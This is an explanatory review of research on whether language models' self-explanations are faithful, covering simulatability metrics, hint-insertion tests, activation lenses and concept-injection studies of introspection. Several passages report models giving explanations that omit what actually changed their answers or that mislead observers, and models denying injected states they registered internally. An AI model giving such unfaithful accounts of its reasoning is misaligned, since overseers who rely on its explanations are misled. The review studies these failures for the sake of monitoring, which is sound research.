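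Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning is not merely a justification after the fact. That is a good answer to whether the reasoning matters, but it doesn't make the reasoning a more accurate report of causes. It may even make the omission of the hint worse, because the hint led the model to write arguments for one option, those arguments changed the answer, and the reader sees only the arguments.

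### When the written reasoning is needed

Lanham and colleagues suspected that the model ignored its reasoning when it could answer without it, so they compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, larger models again changed their answers less often, and models of the same size did so less often on easier sums. Whether a model needs reasoning therefore depends on how hard the task is for it, and a more capable model may not need a chain of thought that a weaker one does.

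This can be true even though Siegel and colleagues found that larger models give more faithful explanations, because the two studies measured different things. A larger model may depend less on its written reasoning and still be better at mentioning what influenced it.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that chains of thought are most useful for monitoring when a task is too complex for the model to solve without them, because the model then has to write down steps it needs. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this but point out that a necessary chain of thought can still be incomplete. A model may have to write out an applicant's income and debts to reach a decision, yet never mention that the applicant's religion affected its judgment.

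### Consistent outputs and inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether its explanations are faithful. Each test changes some text and compares the outputs. A faithful model would pass, but so might a model that computes its answers and explanations in separate ways that happen to agree.

They also ran eight tests on 11 models, and the results varied widely. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. The results for GPT-2, the oldest and weakest of the models, help to explain why. On the same task, it passed 100% of the tests with biasing hints and with rephrased reasoning, but 0% of those with shortened or corrupted reasoning. GPT-2 hardly ever changes its answer, and an unchanged answer counts as a pass in the first two tests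 and a failure in the others.

As an alternative, Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, which compares the input tokens that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. It measures each token's contribution with SHAP, the attribution method that removes many combinations of words. It then divides each contribution by the sum of their absolute sizes, averages the results over all tokens of the explanation, and computes the cosine similarity between the two sets. Here are invented contributions for three words of the film review:

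| Word | Answer | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thin" | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| "but" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "fantastic" | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| CC-SHAP | | 0.99 | −0.09 |

The first explanation depends on much the same words as the answer, while the second depends mainly on "thin". Most of the models' actual scores were close to zero, between about −0.2 and 0.25. Chat models usually scored higher than the versions without chat training, and size made no clear difference. GPT-2 scored 0.05 for explanations given after the answer and 0.00 for chains of thought on e-SNLI, so its tendency to keep the same answer did not give it a high CC-SHAP score.

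Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as only a step towards measuring faithfulness. An obvious gap is that it does not account for the explanation's claims. A model could rely heavily on "fantastic", write that this word made no difference, and still get a high score. It could also get a low score for a good explanation that discusses the thin plot at length before saying that the acting outweighed it.

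One reply to their objection is that inserting text shows more than consistency. Cheah and colleagues point out that if two prompts differ only in the inserted text, that text must have caused the change in the answer. The comparison requires turning sampling off or averaging over many runs. An explanation that leaves out the insertion has then omitted a real cause, which can be established without looking inside the model.

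This reply is more convincing when an explanation omits the inserted word than when it mentions it. An explanation may mention the word because the model detected its influence on the answer, or because the word would look important to any reader. Parcalabescu and Frank are right that outputs alone cannot distinguish these cases.

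## Whether explanations help others predict the model

Another way to test an explanation is to have an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. A model's simulatability is how well an observer can predict its answers, and the simulatability gain is how much the explanation improves those predictions.

For example, if a model's explanation is that it gives more weight to whatever comes after "but", an observer can use this to predict its label for a review with the two clauses swapped. An incomplete explanation can still do well on this prediction test if the part it contains predicts the model's answers, whereas an insertion test counts what the explanation omits.

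### Explanations that give away the answer

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to free-text explanations, with a small language model as the observer. The observer had to predict the answer to the same question the explanation was about, so an explanation could help simply by giving the answer away. For example, "you are likely to be exhausted" reveals that the model chose "exhaustion". The researchers estimated that even explanations written by people gave away the answer to about 85% of common-sense questions.

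They therefore divided the explanations into two groups, according to whether the observer could name the answer from the explanation without seeing the question. Their score averages the accuracy gains in the two groups, weighting them equally. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations give the answer away and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the other 10 lower it from 60% to 40%. The overall gain is 20.5 percentage points, but the adjusted score is (25 − 20) / 2 = 2.5.

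The adjustment made a large difference. With one model's explanations, the observer predicted 93.7% of the answers about pairs of sentences, yet the adjusted score was −15.8 points. Human explanations scored 4.3 on the same task. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations did not follow the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

### Predicting answers to new questions

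Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoided most of this problem in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by having observers predict the model's answers to different questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, for religious reasons. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly is not hard to find.

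Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of follow-up questions on which the model's answer matched what people inferred from the explanation. They left out questions that the explanation did not settle. On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise on these questions than those written after it. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01 to 0.02).

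Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made the models justify an answer they had rejected, so the measure is sensitive to bad explanations. But it has no baseline for how well an observer would predict the answers without reading any explanation. An observer might have predicted many of them anyway, so a precision of 80% could mean that the explanations helped a lot or hardly at all.

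### Normalized Simulatability Gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the baseline and divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the fraction of an observer's prediction errors that explanations eliminate. If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value means they lowered the observer's accuracy.

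One study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each prompt described a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave a company, and the model chose between two answers and explained its choice. Each of the seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of cases. Five language models acted as observers, because any single one might have its own peculiarities.

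The two cases in a pair came from the same dataset and, in six of the seven datasets, differed in at most two features. The researchers preferred such neighbours to artificial edits because changing one fact at a time cannot show how facts work together and can produce impossible cases. When they applied the method of Matton and colleagues to cancer patients, it produced a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Questions that differ too much from the original are also a problem, because the answers can depend on information the explanation doesn't cover. If a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, predicting whether it will say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill mostly requires knowing what it would say about dollar bills.

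Two of the datasets are not strictly "real". The employee records are synthetic, and the researchers used a program to generate the dilemmas about self-driving cars. Changing two features at once also makes a failure harder to interpret. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000, but that an otherwise identical manager who was Black and divorced did not. Its first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it omitted whatever changed the answer, but we can't tell from this pair which of the two it was.

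### How much the explanations helped

The explanations of all 18 models helped on average. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 37%. The table shows the smallest and largest model tested in each open family, and two models from each proprietary family.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong with explanation |
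|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
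| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

NSG rose steadily with model size in the Qwen family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score, 36.5%, partly because of how NSG is calculated. Observers predicted Gemini 3 Flash more accurately than Gemma 3 4B both with and without explanations, but Gemini's NSG was lower because observers made fewer errors without explanations. A developer who made a model's behaviour more regular could therefore lower its NSG while making the model easier to predict.

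NSG differed more between datasets than between most models. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where some models' explanations made their answers harder to predict. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the car dilemmas.

The last column of the table counts the explanations that the paper calls highly misleading, which make up 5% to 15% of the total depending on the model. The name is a little too strong, because the count includes cases where the observers would also have been wrong without the explanation. Some errors are unavoidable because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

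In one of the misleading cases, GPT-5.2 reversed its choice in the car dilemma when the researchers swapped the genders. The car could go straight into a barrier, killing the people inside, or swerve and kill people crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 cited the principle of not intervening and explained that pedestrians deserve protection even when they cross illegally. Both principles favoured the barrier in either version, but GPT-5.2 swerved when the men were on the crossing, so the men died in both versions. A reader who trusted the stated principles would have predicted the wrong choice, though one pair of answers is too little to establish a general preference for sparing women.

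### Who does the predicting

Part of the gain came from observers making fewer false predictions that the model's answer would change. Without an explanation, they predicted a changed answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same. With an explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. An explanation can therefore help by making the model's answer seem less likely to change, even if it reveals little about the model's criteria.

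Stronger observers also gained less. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the three open models. Dividing by the possible improvement removes only part of the difference. The two stronger observers have an NSG of about 24%, and the others have 33% to 36%. Today's best models might gain even less, or they might get more from the same explanations.

Explanations helped people very little in a study by Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to variations of yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is more worrying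 because their accuracy barely improved.

Participants' comments help explain this. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led participants away from a correct guess. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

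In the same study, language models also acted as observers, and explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, these observers' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their observers only had to judge what an explanation implied. A gain measured with language models may therefore be weak evidence of how much people would benefit.

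Language models can also make these predictions without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that text classifiers assigned, with several kinds of explanation. The classifier had labelled half of the test texts wrongly, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, observers who knew only the names of the labels scored above 70%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors by making the same mistakes themselves. Explanations then changed few predictions. For a classifier of medical biographies, two explanation methods led to the same score, even though one explained "dentist" by listing words that counted in favour of that label, such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", and the other by listing words that counted against it, such as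 "Scholarship" and "Professor".

Hiding the label names did not solve the problem. When "surgeon" became "Class_0", the most successful explanation just linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon", which revealed what the label meant but nothing about how the classifier worked.

NSG is less vulnerable to this because it subtracts the baseline. Its datasets are also hard. Even the best models averaged only about 67% correct on the six with known answers, so an observer can't predict them well just by giving the correct answer. But an observer that relies on its own judgment may still ignore a good explanation, and NSG would then underestimate how much the explanation helps.

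### Explanations by other models

An explanation could help others predict a model simply because it contains sensible remarks about the case, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

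| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations have a consistent but small advantage over another model's. The other model's explanations improved predictions of the model's behavior 88% to 95% as much as its own did.

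One pair of cases shows where the difference came from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new, poorly paid saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time there, while Claude cited her low salary and junior position for her age and degree. In the neighbouring case, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

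The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. The comparison shows that explanations contain something specific to the model that wrote them, but not that the model found this out by examining its own computation. GPT-5.2 may have learned in training that new employees tend to leave, and used this both to make the prediction and to explain it. The explanation would then match the prediction without describing how the model made it. The researchers also randomized whether the explanation or the answer came first, and an explanation that came first could have shaped the answer.

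The comparison was also rather weak, because the other model had explained its own answer, not the first model's. A more demanding test would give the other model hundreds of the first model's answers and ask it to infer the criteria behind them. Hidden reasoning is unlikely to fully explain the advantage, since the Gemma models had one without any hidden reasoning, though their advantage shrank to 0.8 points when the smallest Gemma model was included. More direct tests of privileged access alter a model's internal states or compare its predictions about itself with an observer's.

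*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found that most of the benefit carried over between models. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Llama 3 8B's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

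The type of explanation mattered more than it had in the studies with yes-or-no questions:

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 points |
| Sentence from the passage chosen by an attribution method | 10 to 17 points |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| Word or phrase chosen by an attribution method | −1 to 1 point |

A sentence selected from outside thus helped far more than the reasons the model gave after answering. Chains of thought helped most, but this may be partly because they described the passage. In one published example, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the passage doesn't mention the office the follow-up question is about.

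### Prediction and mechanism

An explanation can predict a model's answers well without describing what produces them, so good prediction doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write out series of flips for named coins, each with its own probability of heads. If the model correctly reports that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a reader can predict roughly how often it will write heads, but the report doesn't describe how the network produces the flips. For coins whose probability it had never seen stated, the model's flips still reflected the probability, but the values it reported were less accurate than the average over all the coins would have been.

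Real neighbouring cases make one such error hard to detect. Suppose a model decides whether employees will leave by looking at their position, but its explanation cites their salary. Executives in the data never have low salaries, so position and salary tend to suggest the same decision, and the wrong explanation often predicts the model's decision correctly. A low-paid executive would separate the two features, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives this case as an example of an unrealistic edit. The error matters little to somebody who only wants to predict decisions about ordinary employees, but an auditor who needs to know which feature the model uses would need the artificial case.

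An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of its computation, but nobody can read them and predict an answer. An ordinary explanation can fail in a similar way if the reader and the model disagree about a fact. For example, a model might explain that omnivores can use chopsticks, and really apply this rule. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect it to say that pigs can use chopsticks, but if the model wrongly treats pigs as herbivores, it will say that they can't.

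An explanation can also fail the test when it truthfully says that the choice was arbitrary. In one car dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 said it was choosing arbitrarily because it had to pick one. If that was true, even the best possible observer could only guess what it would choose next, and the explanation would get no credit. The researchers suggest running both the model and the observer repeatedly and comparing how often each gives each answer. An observer who predicts an even split would then be right if the model's answers are split evenly.

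## Whether a model has access to its own computation

A model's own explanations predict its answers slightly better than another model's explanations do, but this advantage could come from what the model learned in training. Researchers test whether models can report their internal states by reading or changing the activations and checking whether the model's report matches them.

In reporting on its own computation, a model might detect an internal state, name it, or explain its effects. Suppose a language model labels "The plot is thin but the acting is fantastic" positive, and an activation representing disappointment is strong at the word "thin". The model might detect that something is unusually active without identifying it. It might name the state as disappointment. Or it might explain that the disappointment made "positive" less likely but the praise outweighed it. Explaining requires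 information about what the state caused, so a model could name every active concept correctly and still give a wrong explanation.

### What stored activations make available

One argument against introspection is that a language model discards its computation after each token and keeps only the chosen token. A model that explains its label would therefore have only the text to base its explanation on, like any other reader of the conversation.

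When a transformer explains its answer, it can draw on activations from the position where it chose that answer. At each position, every attention head computes a key and a value that all later positions can use. Programs that run language models usually store these keys and values, but can also recompute them from the text, because the activations at a position depend only on its own token and earlier ones. For example, if a model labels a film review "positive" and then writes "because the acting outweighs the plot", its attention heads can use activations from the position where it chose "positive".

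However, attention can retrieve a representation from a previous position only if an earlier layer computed it, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out in a study of Anthropic's Claude models. A head in layer 20 draws on the vectors that entered layer 20 at previous positions, which contain the results of layers 1 to 19. If a 40-layer model computes the answer "positive" in layer 30, later positions can use that result only in layers 31 to 40. They can use the output of layer 40 only through the token it produced.

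The stored keys and values also omit the attention weights and the numbers inside the feed-forward networks, keeping only the effects these had on the running vector. A later position can therefore draw on intermediate results more easily than on the steps that led to them. If someone pastes the review and its label into a new conversation with a different prompt, the activations will differ from those that produced the original answer.

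The architecture thus allows a model to use its earlier activations in an explanation, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one and added the tens.

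This is how people learn to add at school, and it gives the right answer, but it does not describe the computation the researchers found.

Anthropic later invited outside experts to comment on the work of Gurnee and colleagues. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues compare the addition case to people's mistaken accounts of their own thinking. They think people can introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step computations. If models are similar, we might expect them to report the steps of a long calculation better than two fast routes that run side by side.

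### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activations that it can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, builds on an older one called the logit lens. A language model multiplies its final vector by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. The Jacobian lens replaces those layers with their average effect:

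J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h(t) is the vector at position t in the layer of interest, and h_final(t′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h(t) would change h_final(t′). The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts. "Norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies before multiplying by W.

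The lens averages over prompts to find directions that generally make a word more likely. For example, suppose a small change in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3, 2 and 1 in three prompts. The average effect is 2, so the lens links this direction to "spider". A change in another direction raises the score by 6 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in each of the others. Its average effect is zero, so the lens doesn't link it to "spider", even though it strongly promotes the word in one prompt.

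The result is a ranked list of words for each layer and position. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was near the top of the list just before it answered "Soccer". The researchers then removed the activation's component in the "Soccer" direction and added an equally large component in the "Rugby" direction, and the model answered "Rugby".

They call the part of an activation that a small number of these directions can reproduce, typically up to 25, its J-space component. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. To test whether reports depend on this part in particular, they recorded the model's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. This gave a vector for each concept, and the J-space component typically made up only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They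 then repeated the swaps with each part separately, scaled to the same size, and counted how often the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers:

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Directions from the Jacobian lens | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |
| The rest, with the J-space component held fixed | 0% |

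The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, which makes the gap between 59% and 5% less surprising. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some relationship with reports follows from the method. The experiment also scaled both parts to the same size, which made the J-space component much larger than it normally is. Still, the experiment shows that a model can represent a concept mostly in a form that has little direct effect on what it reports.

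The same directions also affect reasoning that the model does not write down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. If the model explained its original answer by saying that spiders have eight legs, it would be naming a concept it had used.

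### What the invited experts concluded

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to this theory, the brain has many specialized systems that work separately, and people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can use. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

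Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark and see close parallels with the human workspace, but they also list differences. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. The first draft of the study had not shown this for Claude. The researchers then ran more tests and found that ambiguous information did settle quickly into one interpretation in the later layers.

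Four researchers associated with Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, are more cautious. In their part of the commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that models can report and reason with some of their representations, but they are less sure that these representations belong to a single system. Some might be reportable because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and they might have little else in common. In that case, a model that reports one kind of state accurately might be unable to report another.

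Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and he replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He explains that such a memory would be useful because a model looks up facts before it is clear which ones it will need. When it reads "Michael Jordan", for example, it looks up "basketball" and "Chicago". Many later computations may use "basketball", so it helps to store that fact in the same form for all of them. That form is likely to be related to the one that produces the word, because the model sometimes has to output it.

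Nanda also considered a simpler explanation for some of the swaps. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general direction for French things with one for capitals, without first identifying France. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked much better, which counts against this explanation. But in some of the prompts Nanda tried on Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well.

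He expects the lens to miss important concepts and to produce many false positives. It can only name concepts that have their own token, and it doesn't show how they relate to one another. A list containing "thin", "fantastic" and "positive" wouldn't show whether the model had weighed the plot against the acting.

### Injecting a concept

A model that says it is thinking about bread in a conversation about baking could have inferred this from the text. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a test that rules this out, devised in 2025 by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. Lindsey added a vector representing a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Since the text doesn't mention the concept, a correct report must depend on the activations.

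*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that models sometimes detected an injected concept and named it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. According to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026), Claude Opus detected the change about one time in five and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, so guessing is unlikely to explain a detection rate of 20%. But the model missed about four in five injections, including at least some that were strong enough to detect.

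Lindsey also reports that some models could use their earlier intentions to tell their own output from text a researcher inserted in their reply. This ability is closer to ordinary self-explanation, because it concerns whether the model meant to write something. He stresses that all these abilities are highly unreliable and depend on context.

A model may also register an injection without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anything had happened, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the middle of the network, which weakened in the final layers. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues on the same experiments, explains that the injection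 slightly raised the probability of "yes", though the model would still almost certainly answer "no".

When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Kulveit measures this by mutual information, which is how much the model's answer reveals about the injected concept. It rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the answers still left most of the uncertainty about the concept unresolved.

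The injection was in an earlier part of the conversation, so the result supports the point about stored activations. A model's denial that it noticed anything is only weak evidence that it lacks access to the state, because a different prompt can change the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of the test that separates naming an injected thought from detecting one. They began Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought and let the model fill in what the thought was. When they injected the "lightning" direction while the model was reading the question, it answered "lightning", and it named the injected concept correctly in most trials. It also named a thought when they had injected nothing, and its most likely answer was then "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so this answer may also reflect something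 in its activations.

### An injected state or just an unusual one

An injection could lead to the right answer without any introspection, by disturbing the model in a way that makes "yes" more likely in general. *Introspection or entropy?* tests for this in open models by also asking unrelated factual questions. If an injection raises the probability of "yes" both for "Do you detect an injected thought?" and for "Can people breathe under water?", a "yes" to the first question is not evidence of detection. The paper concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for distinguishing introspection from reports that merely correlate with an internal state.

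Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different problem. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had injected a concept, so a model that only detects that something is unusual would give the same answers as one that recognizes interference with its activations. They therefore added a third condition, "gaslight", in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept, without any direct change to the activations.

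Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detected something unusual but not where it came from. They could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot modify those models' activations.

This is a good argument against the claim that models recognize tampering, but it matters less for everyday explanations, where nobody injects anything. If a prompt that mentions many bakeries makes "bread" unusually active and the model reports that it is thinking about bread, the report is correct even if the model wrongly attributes the thought to an injection. Giving the wrong source would still be a serious problem in an explanation, which is supposed to give causes.

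Singh and colleagues also think that a report can depend on an internal state without being introspection. A model that labels a review positive uses its activations to do so, but nobody says it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment. Similarly, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length. It would detect many injections without representing anything about the model's own processing. They say introspection in the strong sense requires a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". They accept that other definitions are easier to meet, and that the researchers they criticize did not claim to have shown the strong kind.

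Accuracy alone can't settle whether a model has access to its own computation, so they call for evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the model. Claude shows some hints of one. Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. The concept appeared in the lens anyway, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials, compared with 17% before the model was trained as an assistant. These words never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers call this a tentative sign of self-monitoring, because the words might be a reaction to the instruction rather than to the failure.

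A model that detects a state may also not be able to name it. Singh and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who argue that models can notice an anomaly but cannot identify the injected concept. This seems to conflict with the results for Claude and Qwen 32B, though Qwen's identification was far from perfect.

In *LLM Introspection*, a review from 4 December, Shiller (2026) repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined whether models fail to report injections because they tend to deny having mental states. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. The most promising models are those that only their developers can examine. Since open models can produce similar results without introspecting, Shiller thinks these developers now have to show that their models are different.

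### Predictable from the text

In another kind of experiment, researchers ask models to report their natural states, without injecting anything. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some of them with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance, which looked like evidence that it could read its own activations.

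But the sentences described right and wrong actions, such as telling a baby "I loved her" or "I hated her", and one way of forming the groups largely separated the right actions from the wrong ones. When Singh and colleagues used groups unrelated to meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. In another version, where the groups followed the main direction of variation in the activations, a simple classifier that saw only the starting vectors of the words did at least as well as the model. Both results suggest the model could have solved the original task by reading the sentences.

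They found the same weakness in a test of whether models have access to how they resolve conflicts between what they learned and information in a prompt. For example, a prompt might include the claim that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to sort such cases into three groups according to which belief was stronger in their activations, and were right 42% to 54% of the time. A classifier given only the starting vectors for "France" and "Rome" was right 50% to 57% of the time.

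The classifier's success shows that the task can be solved without access to the model's internal states, which is enough to undermine the original conclusion. It doesn't prove that the models used the same clues, because the classifier learned from many more examples than the 30 in the model's prompt.

### Predicting one's own answers

Models can also predict their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, define introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from the training data. They fine-tuned each model to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. For comparison, they trained other models on the same information about that model's behaviour. The model predicted its own behaviour better than the others did.

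Further training then changed GPT-4o's behaviour without teaching it new answers to questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. For its stance on ethical questions, the figures were 76.0% and 24.0%. The model had therefore not simply memorized facts about its earlier behaviour. But on average, most of its predictions were still wrong, and models did poorly at predicting properties of long outputs such as stories.

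Self-prediction does not require a model to examine how it reaches an answer. To predict the first letter of its label for a review, it can work out that it would answer "positive" and then report "p". Singh and colleagues point out that this simulation relies on privileged access, but not on a representation of the model's own processing. The prediction would not explain why the model gives that answer.

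Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about an internal state than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. A model does not meet this standard just by predicting its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. An outsider could also run the first model on the prompt and look at its answer, which takes no more computation than having the model simulate itself.

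Song and colleagues developed their standard in response to a weaker one, and compared the two using temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accepted a model's correct inference of its own temperature as a minimal form of introspection, but rejected a model's description of the process behind its "creative" writing. Song and colleagues object that a model can guess its temperature from how strange its text is, as any reader could. In their experiments, models could appear to introspect by the weaker standard while failing the stricter one.

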